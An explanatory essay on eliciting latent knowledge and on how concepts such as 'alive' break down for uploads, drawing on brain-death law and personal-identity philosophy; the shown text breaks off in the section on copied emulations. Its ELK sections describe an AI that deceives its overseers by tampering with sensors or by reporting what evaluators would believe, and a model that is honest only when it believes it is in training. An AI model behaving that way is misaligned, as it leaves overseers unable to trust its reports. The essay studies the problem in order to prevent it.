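# Everyday human concepts in radically transformed futures, and whether an AI must judge them

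## What is narrow elicitation, and what would it ask about the future?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its sensors do not show. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard examples in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on making powerful AI systems do what people intend. They deliberately limited the problem to a "narrow" version, in which people ask the AI only about things they already understand, and only where the answer would be beyond dispute once the facts were known.

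Today, knowing the facts is usually enough to tell whether people are all right. A doctor who knows every fact about a patient rarely has to wonder whether the patient is alive. Words such as "alive", "the same person" and "in control" work because the features they combine normally occur together. For example, a breathing body usually belongs to someone who remembers yesterday and makes her own decisions. Uploading (running an emulation of a particular person's brain on a computer) would separate those features, as would copying, merging or heavily enhancing minds. Someone could then know all the facts and still not know whether these words apply.

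### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues introduce ELK with a toy case. An AI runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators, so the AI operates them, choosing its actions by search. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage to come. People judge which predictions look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then carries out the sequence that this second model scores highest.

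Some sequences are simple enough for the owner to follow, but others involve so many actuators that nobody can follow them, and people can judge those only by the forecast footage. A plan that stops the thief may end in exactly the same footage as one that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and nothing in the search favours the plan that stops the thief.

More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, partly because a clever enough plan could defeat them all, and partly because something is badly wrong if the owner must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. They would rather use information the predictor already has. If it correctly predicts that the screen will still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one, its computation must somewhere account for the theft and the tampering.

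The predictor "knows" about the theft in that sense. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. One informal sign they look for is a feature of the computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and helps the predictor forecast better by doing so.

### Two reporters with the same score

To get the knowledge out, they add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in ordinary language. The reporter is hard to train because nobody can supply correct labels for cases where the tampering fooled everyone. The obvious plan is to train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is blatant, and hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard ones.

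Two very different reporters would get identical scores in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into terms people use. Suppose the predictor records what lies at every point (x, y, z), while the owner thinks of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports which of the owner's options covers its location. The human simulator infers what a person watching the forecast footage would believe, ignoring where the diamond is.

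While the footage is reliable, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. If a thief rigs the camera well enough, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. An owner with a human simulator therefore still has an AI that gains by deceiving him. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, the human simulator also scores better than the direct translator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

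Much of the 2021 work consists of attempts to break this tie. In one attempt, the person who planned the tampering supplies the labels, since he knows what he did. In another, AI assistants help people understand more of what they see. In both cases, Christiano and colleagues can describe a reporter that imitates the better-informed person and still misses tampering that exploits physics that person doesn't know. They also try penalising complicated reporters, since they expect imitating a whole human to be more complicated than looking up one fact. But if the predictor models the world in very fine detail, translating its model of atoms into facts about diamonds could be more complicated still. Penalising computation time works somewhat better, and they leave it open for further research.

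### Which questions are narrow

Christiano and colleagues count a question as narrow elicitation if it already means something to the person asking it and if anyone who knew what was really going on could give only one correct answer. A question can meet the second condition even if the person asking has no way to find out the answer. For example, the owner of the SmartVault may be unable to tell whether his diamond is there, but anyone who had seen the theft would answer without hesitation.

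Six questions show where the line falls.

| Question | Narrow? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond in the room? | Yes | Anyone who saw the thief leave with it would say no. |
| Does the camera show what is really happening? | Yes | People know what a false picture is, even if they could not explain how someone produced this one. |
| Was this man replaced by an actor? | Yes | A kidnapping and a double are plain events, however well someone conceals them. |
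| Is this upload the same woman? | No | Someone who knew everything about her brain, the scan and the program could still be unsure. |
| Did this advertisement corrupt my values? | No | It may have worked in a way that the viewer has no concepts to describe. |
| Is this future good? | No | The answer may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. |

The three exclusions have different causes. The upload is excluded because people learned to use the phrase "the same woman" where one body and one stream of memories went together. The advertisement is excluded because human understanding is limited. Christiano and colleagues allow the AI to treat as chance whatever people cannot model, so a subtle manipulation could pass as noise, and they look for a separate defence against it. They also put the question of whether a future is good far outside the scope of narrow ELK. Their example is an alien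 form of life whose moral value people may not yet have the concepts to judge.

Whether a question is narrow also depends on the situation in which someone asks it. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs, the owner has plainly lost it. Christiano and colleagues call it a non-central example of robbery if somebody instead exchanges the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, and in that case it is no longer obvious that the diamond is gone. Likewise, "Is she alive?" is a narrow question about nearly everybody now living but would not be one about an upload. A list of questions approved in advance would therefore not keep an AI within the narrow range, because someone or something would still have to notice when a familiar question was no longer narrow.

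Christiano and colleagues want narrow answers only because they think the AI's main task is to keep present people safe and give them room to become wiser. Each person would choose who should judge next, and wiser people later in this chain of delegates could decide what a good future would be.

They present this as a hope with "a good chance" of being right, and it depends on their further claim that a future in which it is unclear whether people are alive has already gone wrong. Their second reason, which they recommend to most readers over the first, is that research should start with the plain cases anyway, since every method they know of fails even there. If narrow answers turned out not to be enough for safety, the second reason would still hold and the vault would be as good a research problem as before, but the plan to use its solution to guide a powerful AI would be incomplete.

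### ELK in 2026

Nobody has published a solution that works in the worst case, the standard set in 2021, but the field now has a more exact statement of the difficulty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) restates ELK with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose nodes represent facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the reward the agent receives. Arrows between facts show what causes what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the agent can see when it decides.

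The main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its developers want to ask it whether the sun was shining, which is labelled *Y*. The developers have no measurement of *Y*, so the training reward cannot depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to the reward. It does have arrows from *Y* to the measurements, because sunshine affects them. A capable AI can therefore use the measurements to make a good guess at *Y*, even though nobody can check the answer.

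This set-up lets Friedl and colleagues separate two things that are easy to run together. An answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if *y* is the AI's own best guess, that is, if for every other possible value *ŷ*

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the AI observes),

with both probabilities taken from the AI's own model of the world. A football referee who relies on a linesman with a 99% success rate, on the one day the linesman gets it wrong, makes an honest call that is not truthful. For a sufficiently capable AI with enough information the two coincide, under conditions that the paper spells out, and that makes it tempting to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

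The paper's theorems explain why that may fail. They concern an "evaluation simulator", an AI that says whatever its evaluator would believe; a human simulator is one whose evaluator is a person. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern that the AI can learn, then every AI that performs optimally across all conditions is an evaluation simulator. A simulator can also arise when the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in training as correct or faulty. The AI may have learned to recognise correct code, or it may have learned to predict what this engineer would say, and the difference will show only on code whose bugs are too subtle for her. Training may produce the simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes anywhere outside the training conditions and the training method does not favour some equally capable AIs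 over others.

The title is rather stronger than the theorem, which is worded with "may" and applies only to methods that choose between AIs by their behaviour alone. It doesn't cover a method that examines the inside of the network or reliably tilts training towards the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion informally in 2021, which is why they spent so long on penalties for bad reporters. Friedl and colleagues have made the worry precise, but they offer no way round it.

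*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) continues work on the problem, which it describes using the 2021 terms "direct translator" and "human simulator". Its method trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and includes that quality in the input, in the hope that people can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. The paper also cites earlier evidence that there is something to elicit. Language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found, without using labels, patterns in the models' internal activity that correlate with truth.

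The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now aims to produce mechanistic explanations, which derive a network's behaviour from its internal workings instead of sampling its outputs. It calls this the most promising approach to the broader agenda laid out in its ELK report. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, hopes that such explanations could reveal, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. In *Returning to ARC* he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In 2021 he had put the chance that worst-case ELK is solvable at all at perhaps 50%, but the two estimates are of different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that he has lost confidence. The work is still far from questions about people, or even diamonds. One of ARC's recent projects is a contest to improve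 its methods for estimating the outputs of random networks.

Friedl and colleagues also have to assume that each question has an answer, whether or not the AI gives it honestly. In their formal version, every question is about the value of one variable, and the developers and the AI share a list of variables. They acknowledge that an advanced AI might divide the world into quite different variables, and they ask what an honest answer would be if the question matched nothing in the AI's model.

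An upload would raise a difficulty even if the AI and its developers agreed on every variable. Both might know that the woman's heart has stopped, that the program has her memories, and that it makes the choices she would have made. An honest AI could report each of these facts correctly, but the word "alive" does not settle which of them matters when they point to different answers. The AI might therefore have no honest yes or no answer to whether she is alive, and narrow elicitation leaves that question out. But the plan that narrow elicitation is meant to serve begins with keeping people safe, and an AI cannot pursue that aim without some way to tell whether it has succeeded. It remains an open question how the AI could tell when "safe", "alive" and "in control" are themselves unclear.

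## How does an everyday concept stop giving answers?

People may be unable to answer "Is she alive?" for quite different reasons, and more information helps with only some of them.

Suppose a climber fails to return from a mountain. Nobody in the village knows whether she is alive, but the rescue party that finds her will know. The word "alive" still has a clear meaning here, and the villagers are only ignorant of a fact. The owner of the SmartVault is ignorant in the same way when a rigged camera shows him a diamond that may be gone. ELK is an attempt to solve this kind of ignorance.

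Someone could count every hair on a balding man's head and still not know whether to call him bald. He is a borderline case, and this is ordinary vagueness. It does little harm, because everyone agrees that losing hair brings a man closer to being bald, and anyone who needs a cutoff can choose one. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Someone else might prefer 1.84, but the difference would matter very little.

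An upload would be a case of concept breakdown, because it would have some of the features that normally go together in a living person but lack others. It would not sit halfway along a scale from dead to alive. Nobody could settle its status by picking a convenient number, since the choice might decide whether a machine holds a person or a recording.

Some philosophers, called epistemicists, think that vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and that even "bald" has an exact boundary nobody can discover. If "alive" had one too, there would always be a correct answer to whether an upload is alive. But this would not help in practice, because people could not check an AI that claimed to have found the boundary, and it is hard to see why they should care which side their own upload fell on.

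### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann explained in "Verifiability" (1945) why even a word that has never caused trouble can fail to settle a new case. He was arguing against the idea that observation can conclusively verify a statement such as "There is a cat next door". In his example, a man goes next door, sees the cat, strokes it and hears it purr. If the creature later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, he might call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle which, because people never needed a rule for such animals.

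Waismann called this feature of words open texture. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating points about meaning from points about knowledge, and the cat example does combine two doubts. The man may wonder whether he has looked closely enough, and even after he has seen everything, he may wonder what to call the thing. Only the doubt about what to call it bears on uploads.

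Shapiro and Roberts also quote a more realistic example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The word "mother" is not vague, and people nearly always know who a child's mother is. Adoption aside, they could assume that one woman produced the egg, carried the fetus and brought up the child. Reproductive medicine can divide these roles among three women, and Blackburn thinks it is pointless to ask which of them is the real mother.

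A word can have open texture for centuries without anyone noticing, as "cat" has. It breaks down when the awkward cases actually occur. Waismann thought more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but never open texture, because nobody can write rules for possibilities nobody has foreseen.

He made the same claim about gold, imagining a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would now disagree. Following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they hold that "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar samples, and that physicists can find out whether the new substance has it. If "alive" worked like that, biologists could settle the hard cases by research, and the concept's apparent breakdown would only be ignorance. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people sort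 things for many purposes besides science. For example, cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, although a biologist has more reason to group them with oranges.

### Five features of being alive

A small invented table shows why past use cannot settle a new case.

| Feature | Woman out walking | Man buried last week | Patient on a ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her or his heart beats | Yes | No | Yes |
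| Breathes without help | Yes | No | No |
| Has working brain reflexes | Yes | No | No |
| Could be conscious | Yes | No | No |
| Body heals and grows | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Alive?** | **Yes** | **No** | **?** |

Someone who learned the word "alive" from people like the walker and the buried man could have relied on any of the five features. One person might go by the heartbeat and another by whether somebody could wake up. They would agree about everyone they met, and have no reason to suspect a difference, until they met the patient on the ventilator.

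Very many rules for what counts as alive fit past use. Five yes-or-no features give 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. If people have only ever met the two in which the features are all present or all absent, each of the other 30 could count as alive or not. That leaves 2³⁰ possible rules, just over a billion. Most are absurd, but 7,579 remain even after we use common sense to exclude any rule on which gaining one of these features could turn a living person into a dead one.

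People have encountered more than two combinations. A polio patient in an iron lung could not breathe unaided but could talk, and nobody doubted that he was alive. Each combination that people settle this way halves the number of rules left from the billion. But the polio patient's case doesn't settle whether someone who has a heartbeat but will never talk again is alive.

The two reporters in the SmartVault were tied for a similar reason, because they gave the same answers in every training case. But the diamond was either in the room or not, so one of the reporters was right. No such fact makes one rule for "alive" right, unless people have a purpose or concern that favours it.

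### How the ventilator divided death

Doctors first saw patients like the one in the right-hand column in the middle of the twentieth century. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) traces what followed in the United States. Without machines, the brain dies if the heart and lungs fail, and they fail if the brain dies, so hardly anyone spent long between obvious life and obvious death. With mechanical ventilators, hospitals had patients who were unconscious, had no brainstem reflexes and could not breathe for themselves, but whose hearts kept beating. One early name for this condition was *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma".

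In 1968 a committee at Harvard chaired by Henry Beecher proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. The signs it listed included no brainstem reflexes, no spontaneous breathing and a flat electroencephalogram (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). The main reasons it gave were practical: the burden on patients, families and hospitals. Doctors then had no generally accepted way to take a living patient off a ventilator, and the court ruling that let a family member make that choice came only in 1976. Declaring the patient dead avoided this difficulty. It also let transplant surgeons remove organs while blood was still flowing through them.

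The committee did not discover that these patients lacked something everyone had always meant by "alive". Beecher himself left the definition of death to philosophers and theologians, and treated the criteria doctors should use as a separate question. The philosopher Richard Roelofs likewise thought doctors could decide whether to treat brain death as death without deciding whether it really was a kind of death.

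A court soon had to decide the matter for one man. In May 1968 Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall, arrived at the Medical College of Virginia. About twenty hours later a team led by the surgeon Richard Lower removed his heart and kidneys for transplant. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker's brain had stopped working before the operation, so he was already dead. According to Clinton, no American court had previously accepted that as a legal definition of death.

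By then Kansas had passed the first statute recognising brain death, in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. Other states followed with their own versions, and in 1980 the national body that drafts model laws for the states, now called the Uniform Law Commission, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA). *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023) quotes the Act, under which a person is dead after irreversible loss either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Clinton counts thirty-seven states that now have the Act as law. She argues that its drafters won this support partly by declining to explain how the two halves of the definition are related.

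The philosophers and doctors who debated this in those years in effect chose different rows of the table. Robert Veatch chose consciousness, which he thought essential to being human, so he counted a patient who breathes unaided but has permanently lost consciousness as dead. His critics replied that doctors could not be sure consciousness had gone while any of the brain still worked, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living person. Paul Byrne and two colleagues held that a brain that has stopped working might work again unless it is physically destroyed, so they counted all comatose patients as alive. The whole-brain rule in the Act lies between these positions. The United Kingdom adopted a narrower test, based on the brainstem alone, which in practice nearly always gives the same result.

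### The dispute since 1980

Bernat, a neurologist who has defended brain death for four decades, gives a biological reason for it. He takes death to be the end of the organism as a whole, meaning the functions that arise from its parts working together. He thinks those functions end with the brain, even if a machine keeps separate organs going. This looks like the answer that worked for gold, because biologists would be discovering what death had been all along.

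According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's history, the Act rested on evidence that the body soon dies without the brain because the brain keeps its functions integrated. This turned out to be wrong, and biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. Advisory Board (2022), a health-care research firm, notes that bodies in this state have gone through puberty and carried pregnancies. Bernat's opponents mostly accept his definition of death as the end of the organism as a whole, but they think the organism is still there in these patients. The disagreement about who is dead has therefore become one about what counts as an "organism as a whole".

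The Act requires the loss of all brain functions, but Bernat reports that up to half of the patients who are brain-dead by the standard tests have a hypothalamus that still releases enough hormone to control the body's water balance. Neurologists regard this function as trivial. Read literally, though, the Act counts many people as alive whom doctors have correctly declared dead by the accepted tests.

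The Uniform Law Commission tried to fix this. One proposal would have let doctors disregard the hormones (*Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*). Another would have required permanent loss of the capacity for consciousness, of unaided breathing and of brainstem reflexes, instead of the loss of "all functions". The National Catholic Bioethics Center objected to similar wording in *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, arguing that a patient in a coma has brain activity and is still a living person. The Commission paused the work indefinitely in 2023. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany (2024), the chair, vice chair and reporter of its drafting committee, explained in *By Statute or by Common Law?* that a definition with broad support would need more time and public debate. The Commission approved four new model acts in July 2026, and none of those listed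 in Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026) is about death.

The 1980 wording therefore stands, with local exceptions. *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains that in New Jersey, a person with a religious objection can require doctors to use the heart-and-lung definition of death. With identical test results, such a patient could be legally dead in Pennsylvania and legally alive in New Jersey.

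A Texas case from 2026 shows how much can depend on the definition of death. A two-year-old girl nearly drowned in a hotel pool in May, and her doctors in Houston wanted to test her for brain death. Her parents went to court to prevent the test. Most such disputes begin after the diagnosis, according to WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny brain death testing* (2026). Everyone agreed that the girl's heart was beating and that she depended on a ventilator, but nobody yet knew whether her brain had irreversibly stopped. If doctors found that it had, Texas law would have allowed the hospital to withdraw support. A judge granted the parents a temporary injunction, and they moved her to a hospital in Louisiana. She died in August, after hospital staff removed her breathing tubes, according to AP's *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute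 is taken off life support and dies* (2026).

The parents could have been wrong about the girl's chances of recovery, which is a question of fact. But no test could have settled whether a girl with a heartbeat and no brain function counts as dead. The law had settled that for the hospital's purposes, but some of the family's supporters do not accept that law.

Such cases are rare. Thumma and colleagues put brain-based determinations at under half of one percent of all deaths in the United States and about two percent of those in hospitals. For everyone else, "dead" works as it always did. But uploading might put most people in such cases.

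### When is a loss irreversible?

The word "irreversible" in the Act is also hard to apply, because new machines can reverse losses that were once final. In 2019 a group at Yale University led by Nenad Sestan published a test of this on the brains of pigs slaughtered for food. The group connected the brains to a system called BrainEx four hours after the pigs died. *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology* compares the system to an artificial lung combined with a dialysis machine. BrainEx pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid without blood cells through each brain in pulses like a heartbeat, filtered the fluid and supplied drugs to limit cell death.

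After six hours at body temperature, the small blood vessels were carrying fluid again and could respond to drugs. Brain cells were using energy, and fewer had died than in untreated brains. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* adds that a small number of neurons, studied outside the brain, showed activity at their synapses. The researchers saw none of the brain-wide electrical activity that accompanies awareness. However, they had added a drug to the fluid to stop neurons from firing, so this result does not show that such activity was beyond recovery.

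In 2022 the same group tried an adapted system, OrganEx, on whole animals. The researchers stopped the hearts of anaesthetised pigs, waited an hour and then ran the system for six hours. They compared these pigs with others connected to a conventional machine that adds oxygen to the blood and pumps it round the body. In the OrganEx pigs more tissue stayed intact, fewer cells died and the heart regained some electrical activity and contraction. The brain recovered some cellular functions but not organised electrical activity.

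Electrical activity may be achievable, though. *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* (2024) built on the BrainEx method, with a fluid based on whole blood and a liver added to the circuit. The liver helped protect the neurons and the electrical activity of the brain's outer layer.

These results do not mean the pigs were alive, because having living cells is not enough. *Clarifying the paradigm for the ethics of donation and transplantation* (2007) reports that a human cornea can still provide living cells seven days after death, and nobody thinks its owner is alive for that reason. But the experiments do cast doubt on any fixed point at which loss becomes irreversible. If doctors could one day restore a person's brain an hour after it stopped, someone in the same condition that counts as dead today would be a patient awaiting treatment.

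Doctors partly avoid this problem by requiring less than the Act does. Bernat distinguishes an irreversible loss, which available technology cannot reverse, from a permanent one, which will not reverse by itself and nobody will try to reverse. The staff director of the commission behind the Act told Bernat that its members had used the two words interchangeably and had meant "permanent". But whether a loss is permanent depends on what other people intend. Two patients whose hearts stopped five minutes ago could be in the same physical state, but if a team is preparing to revive only one of them, only the other would be dead.

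Transplant surgery has made the definition of death a practical problem. In normothermic regional perfusion, doctors declare a patient dead when circulation stops, and minutes later they attach a pump that restores blood flow to the heart, liver and other organs. They clamp the vessels to the head to keep blood from the brain. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that the US transplant network approved its first national rules for the procedure in November, after surgeons had seen signs of life in cases where blood reached the brain. The rules ask surgeons to cut the vessels as well as clamp them. The federal official in charge of the programme considers the procedure ethical and safe if done properly. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that restarting circulation undoes the condition that made the donor dead. Better clamping would protect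 donors but would not resolve her objection, because doctors would still restart circulation.

### What can invented cases show?

Uploads and people who divide in two do not exist yet, so philosophers have had to imagine them. The American philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that this could work. In a 1972 review of essays on identity, he wrote that asking what sameness of person logically requires in unprecedented circumstances implies that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". The table of five features supports his doubt. If the meaning of "alive" comes entirely from past use, analyzing the word further will not produce an answer about the right-hand column.

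Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, answered Quine in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He agreed that the objection would be fair if imagined cases provoked no reaction, but most people react strongly. If they are told that a machine will destroy their body and build an exact copy on Mars, they feel that they would survive or that they would die, and this is a belief about themselves rather than about a word. Parfit thought such cases reveal what people believe their survival involves and what they care about in it, but he argued that many of these beliefs are false.

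Kathleen Wilkes sided with Quine in *Real People* (1988), but for a different reason. She argued that a good thought experiment in science changes one thing and leaves the relevant background alone, whereas a story in which people split like amoebae changes nearly everything. Readers would need to know how often people split, whether they choose to, and what becomes of marriage, property and punishment. Otherwise they do not know what they are being asked to imagine, and their reactions show little. She preferred to study real cases that already strain the idea of a single person, such as patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain.

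The history of brain death partly supports both sides. Someone asked in 1930 about a warm body with a dead brain would have answered without considering the crowded intensive care wards and transplant waiting lists that later shaped the law. This supports Wilkes. But Veatch cared about consciousness, and Byrne about the risk of abandoning someone who might still be alive. An imagined case could have brought out either concern decades earlier, because the disagreement over such patients was not mainly about the meaning of words.

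Quine's objection and Parfit's reply can both be right, because one concerns what words mean and the other what people value. An AI that had studied every past use of "alive" would still find no answer to whether an upload is alive, though it might learn a lot about what people hope to keep by staying alive. It might also supply what Wilkes found missing, by predicting in detail how people would live in a world of uploads. People could then react to a detailed description of that future instead of a short story, but they would still have to decide which of its features should count.

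## Is an uploaded, copied or merged person still alive?

Suppose a company offers to upload a dying woman, Ruth. Her family would want to know whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be Ruth. The philosopher Chalmers treats these as separate questions in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from a 2010 paper. He points out that a twin who matched him molecule for molecule would be conscious in just the same way, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead.

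The phrase "the same person" can mislead here because it has two meanings. When friends say that a man has not been the same person since his stroke, they mean that he has changed, and they assume he still exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates such remarks from the question of persistence, which is whether someone who existed earlier still exists. Ruth's family are asking about persistence. Comparing the upload's character with hers might not answer them, because an upload with exactly her character might not be Ruth, and Ruth might still exist even if she had lost that character.

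### Four accounts of survival

Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as that organism does. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) argues that a human animal is sitting in your chair and thinking, and that you are the only thing thinking there, so you are that animal. Anyone who rejects this has to explain either why a healthy animal with a working brain cannot think or how you can tell that you are not the animal.

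Animalism implies that if surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another woman's head, Ruth would stay behind with an empty skull and the other woman would have a new brain. Animalists admit that this is hard to believe. The philosopher Paul Snowdon tried to make it easier to believe by imagining a patient whose tumour will kill her unless surgeons replace her brain with a healthy donated one. She would lose her memories and plans, but the operation might still save her life.

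On the psychological view, Ruth survives as whoever inherits her mind in the right way. Memory alone cannot be the link. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but in old age she remembers only her law career. If memory decided identity, the student would be the same person as the lawyer, and the lawyer the same person as the old woman, but the student would not be the same person as the old woman, which is impossible. Defenders therefore appeal to psychological continuity, an overlapping chain in which earlier beliefs, intentions and traits largely cause later ones. The chain also holds through dreamless sleep, because a sleeper keeps her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century accept some version of this view.

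Parfit also explained survival by psychology but denied that identity is important. He compared a person to a club that stops meeting and re-forms years later under the same name and rules. Someone could know everything that happened and still ask whether it is the same club, but there would be nothing left to find out. Parfit thought the same could be true of people. He held that we have reason to care instead about "relation R", which the course notes *What Matters in Survival* define as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause, and he was willing to count any cause as the right kind.

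The philosopher David Lewis wanted to hold that both psychological continuity and identity matter in survival. In 1976 he proposed that a person extends through time as a road extends through space. Each short stretch of a life is a "stage", and a person is the longest series of stages that are all psychologically linked to one another. Two people could then share some of their stages, as two roads can share a stretch.

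| Case | Animalism | Psychological view | Parfit | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scanned, destroyed and emulated | Dead | Alive, if a scan is the right kind of link | No further fact, but relation R holds | Alive, on the same condition |
| Neurons replaced one by one | Alive while the body lives | Alive | No further fact, but relation R holds | Alive |
| One emulation run as two copies | Dead since the scan | Gone, with two new people in her place | Neither copy is her, but she has lost nothing that matters | Two people alive, who share a past |
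| Two people joined into one mind | Both alive if both bodies live | Both gone, with one new person in their place | Relation R holds to each, perhaps weakly | Both alive, sharing a present |

The entries for the psychological view are based on the assumptions that an upload would be conscious and that a person cannot branch. Some defenders of this view reject one assumption or the other.

### A brain scanned, destroyed and emulated

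Chalmers describes one way the company might do it. Technicians freeze the brain, slice it thinly, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave.

According to animalism, Ruth dies during this procedure because no organism survives it. The program might still be a person, since animalism allows for people who are not organisms, such as intelligent robots. An animalist could talk to the upload, like it and oppose its deletion while believing that it came into existence last week with false memories of a childhood.

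Defenders of the psychological view disagree about whether a person could move from one brain to another if a machine copied her mental states across. Some, such as Sydney Shoemaker, think she could. Peter Unger thinks copying is the wrong kind of causal link, and that nobody would survive it. An upload also has to be conscious to inherit a mind in the full sense. Some theorists think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists think the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material, and Chalmers thinks they are closer to the truth.

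He gives an argument that a person would not survive destructive uploading. Suppose a man named Dave has a gentler scan that leaves his brain intact. There are then two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It is natural to think that BioDave is Dave, and so keeps Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could turn him into Dave. If it cannot, destructive uploading kills Dave and creates somebody like him.

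One reply is that Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely continuous with him. That is BioDave while BioDave exists, and DigiDave if BioDave is destroyed. This blocks the argument, but it makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to something else. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the gentle scan as fission and say that Dave survives as both. The optimist must then explain why DigiDave should not have an equal claim to the house.

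### Neurons replaced one by one

Chalmers also gives an argument that Dave could survive. Each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with silicon circuits that do exactly what the old tissue did. After 100 months, none of the original brain is left. Let Dave*ₙ* be the person after *n* months. It seems that Dave*ₙ*₊₁ is always the same person as Dave*ₙ*, since replacing a hundredth of a brain should not create a different person. Identity carries over from step to step, so Dave₁₀₀ is Dave. If 1% seems too much, the steps can be made smaller, until a critic would have to say that replacing a single neuron can kill Dave.

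The argument needs Dave to stay conscious throughout, and Chalmers considers two ways he might not. His consciousness could vanish suddenly, but then replacing a single tiny component would have ended it. It could fade slowly, but the circuits keep Dave's behaviour unchanged, so he would still insist that he saw colours as vividly as ever after most of the colour had gone. Chalmers finds both possibilities much less plausible than Dave's consciousness staying intact. This reasoning assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which nobody has shown.

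Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave can survive it over years, he can presumably survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. At the limit, the whole brain is uploaded at once, which is the destructive upload of the previous case. Chalmers now has an argument that Dave survives this upload and an argument that he dies, and they cannot both be sound.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist about uploading should answer that the intermediate stages matter. People accept that a ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces one plank at a time, but they would call a replica built from scratch a new ship. Parfit would answer that survival can come in degrees, and that many seemingly harmless changes can add up to a large one. Chalmers is fairly confident that a person survives gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that a person also survives instant destructive uploading, but says he would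 hesitate to undergo it.

For most of the 100 months, animalists may agree with Chalmers that Dave survives. If the circuits stay in Dave's skull and his body goes on breathing and digesting, the same animal is alive with an artificial brain, much as a patient can live with an artificial heart. The animal dies only if someone later moves the processing to a computer and discards the body. Chalmers would presumably regard that as a minor change, since Dave's thinking would continue without a break.

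### One emulation run as two copies

Once Ruth is a program, copying her takes no surgery. Suppose that on Tuesday a technician saves the emulation and starts it on two machines, and call the results Ruth-1 and Ruth-2. Each remembers Ruth's life and is continuous with her in the same way. If continuity is enough for identity, then

Ruth = Ruth-1 and Ruth = Ruth-2, so Ruth-1 = Ruth-2.

But by Tuesday evening Ruth-1 is talking to a son and Ruth-2 to a lawyer, and the company could delete one and keep the other. They are two people, so at least one of them is not Ruth, but they have equal claims to be her.

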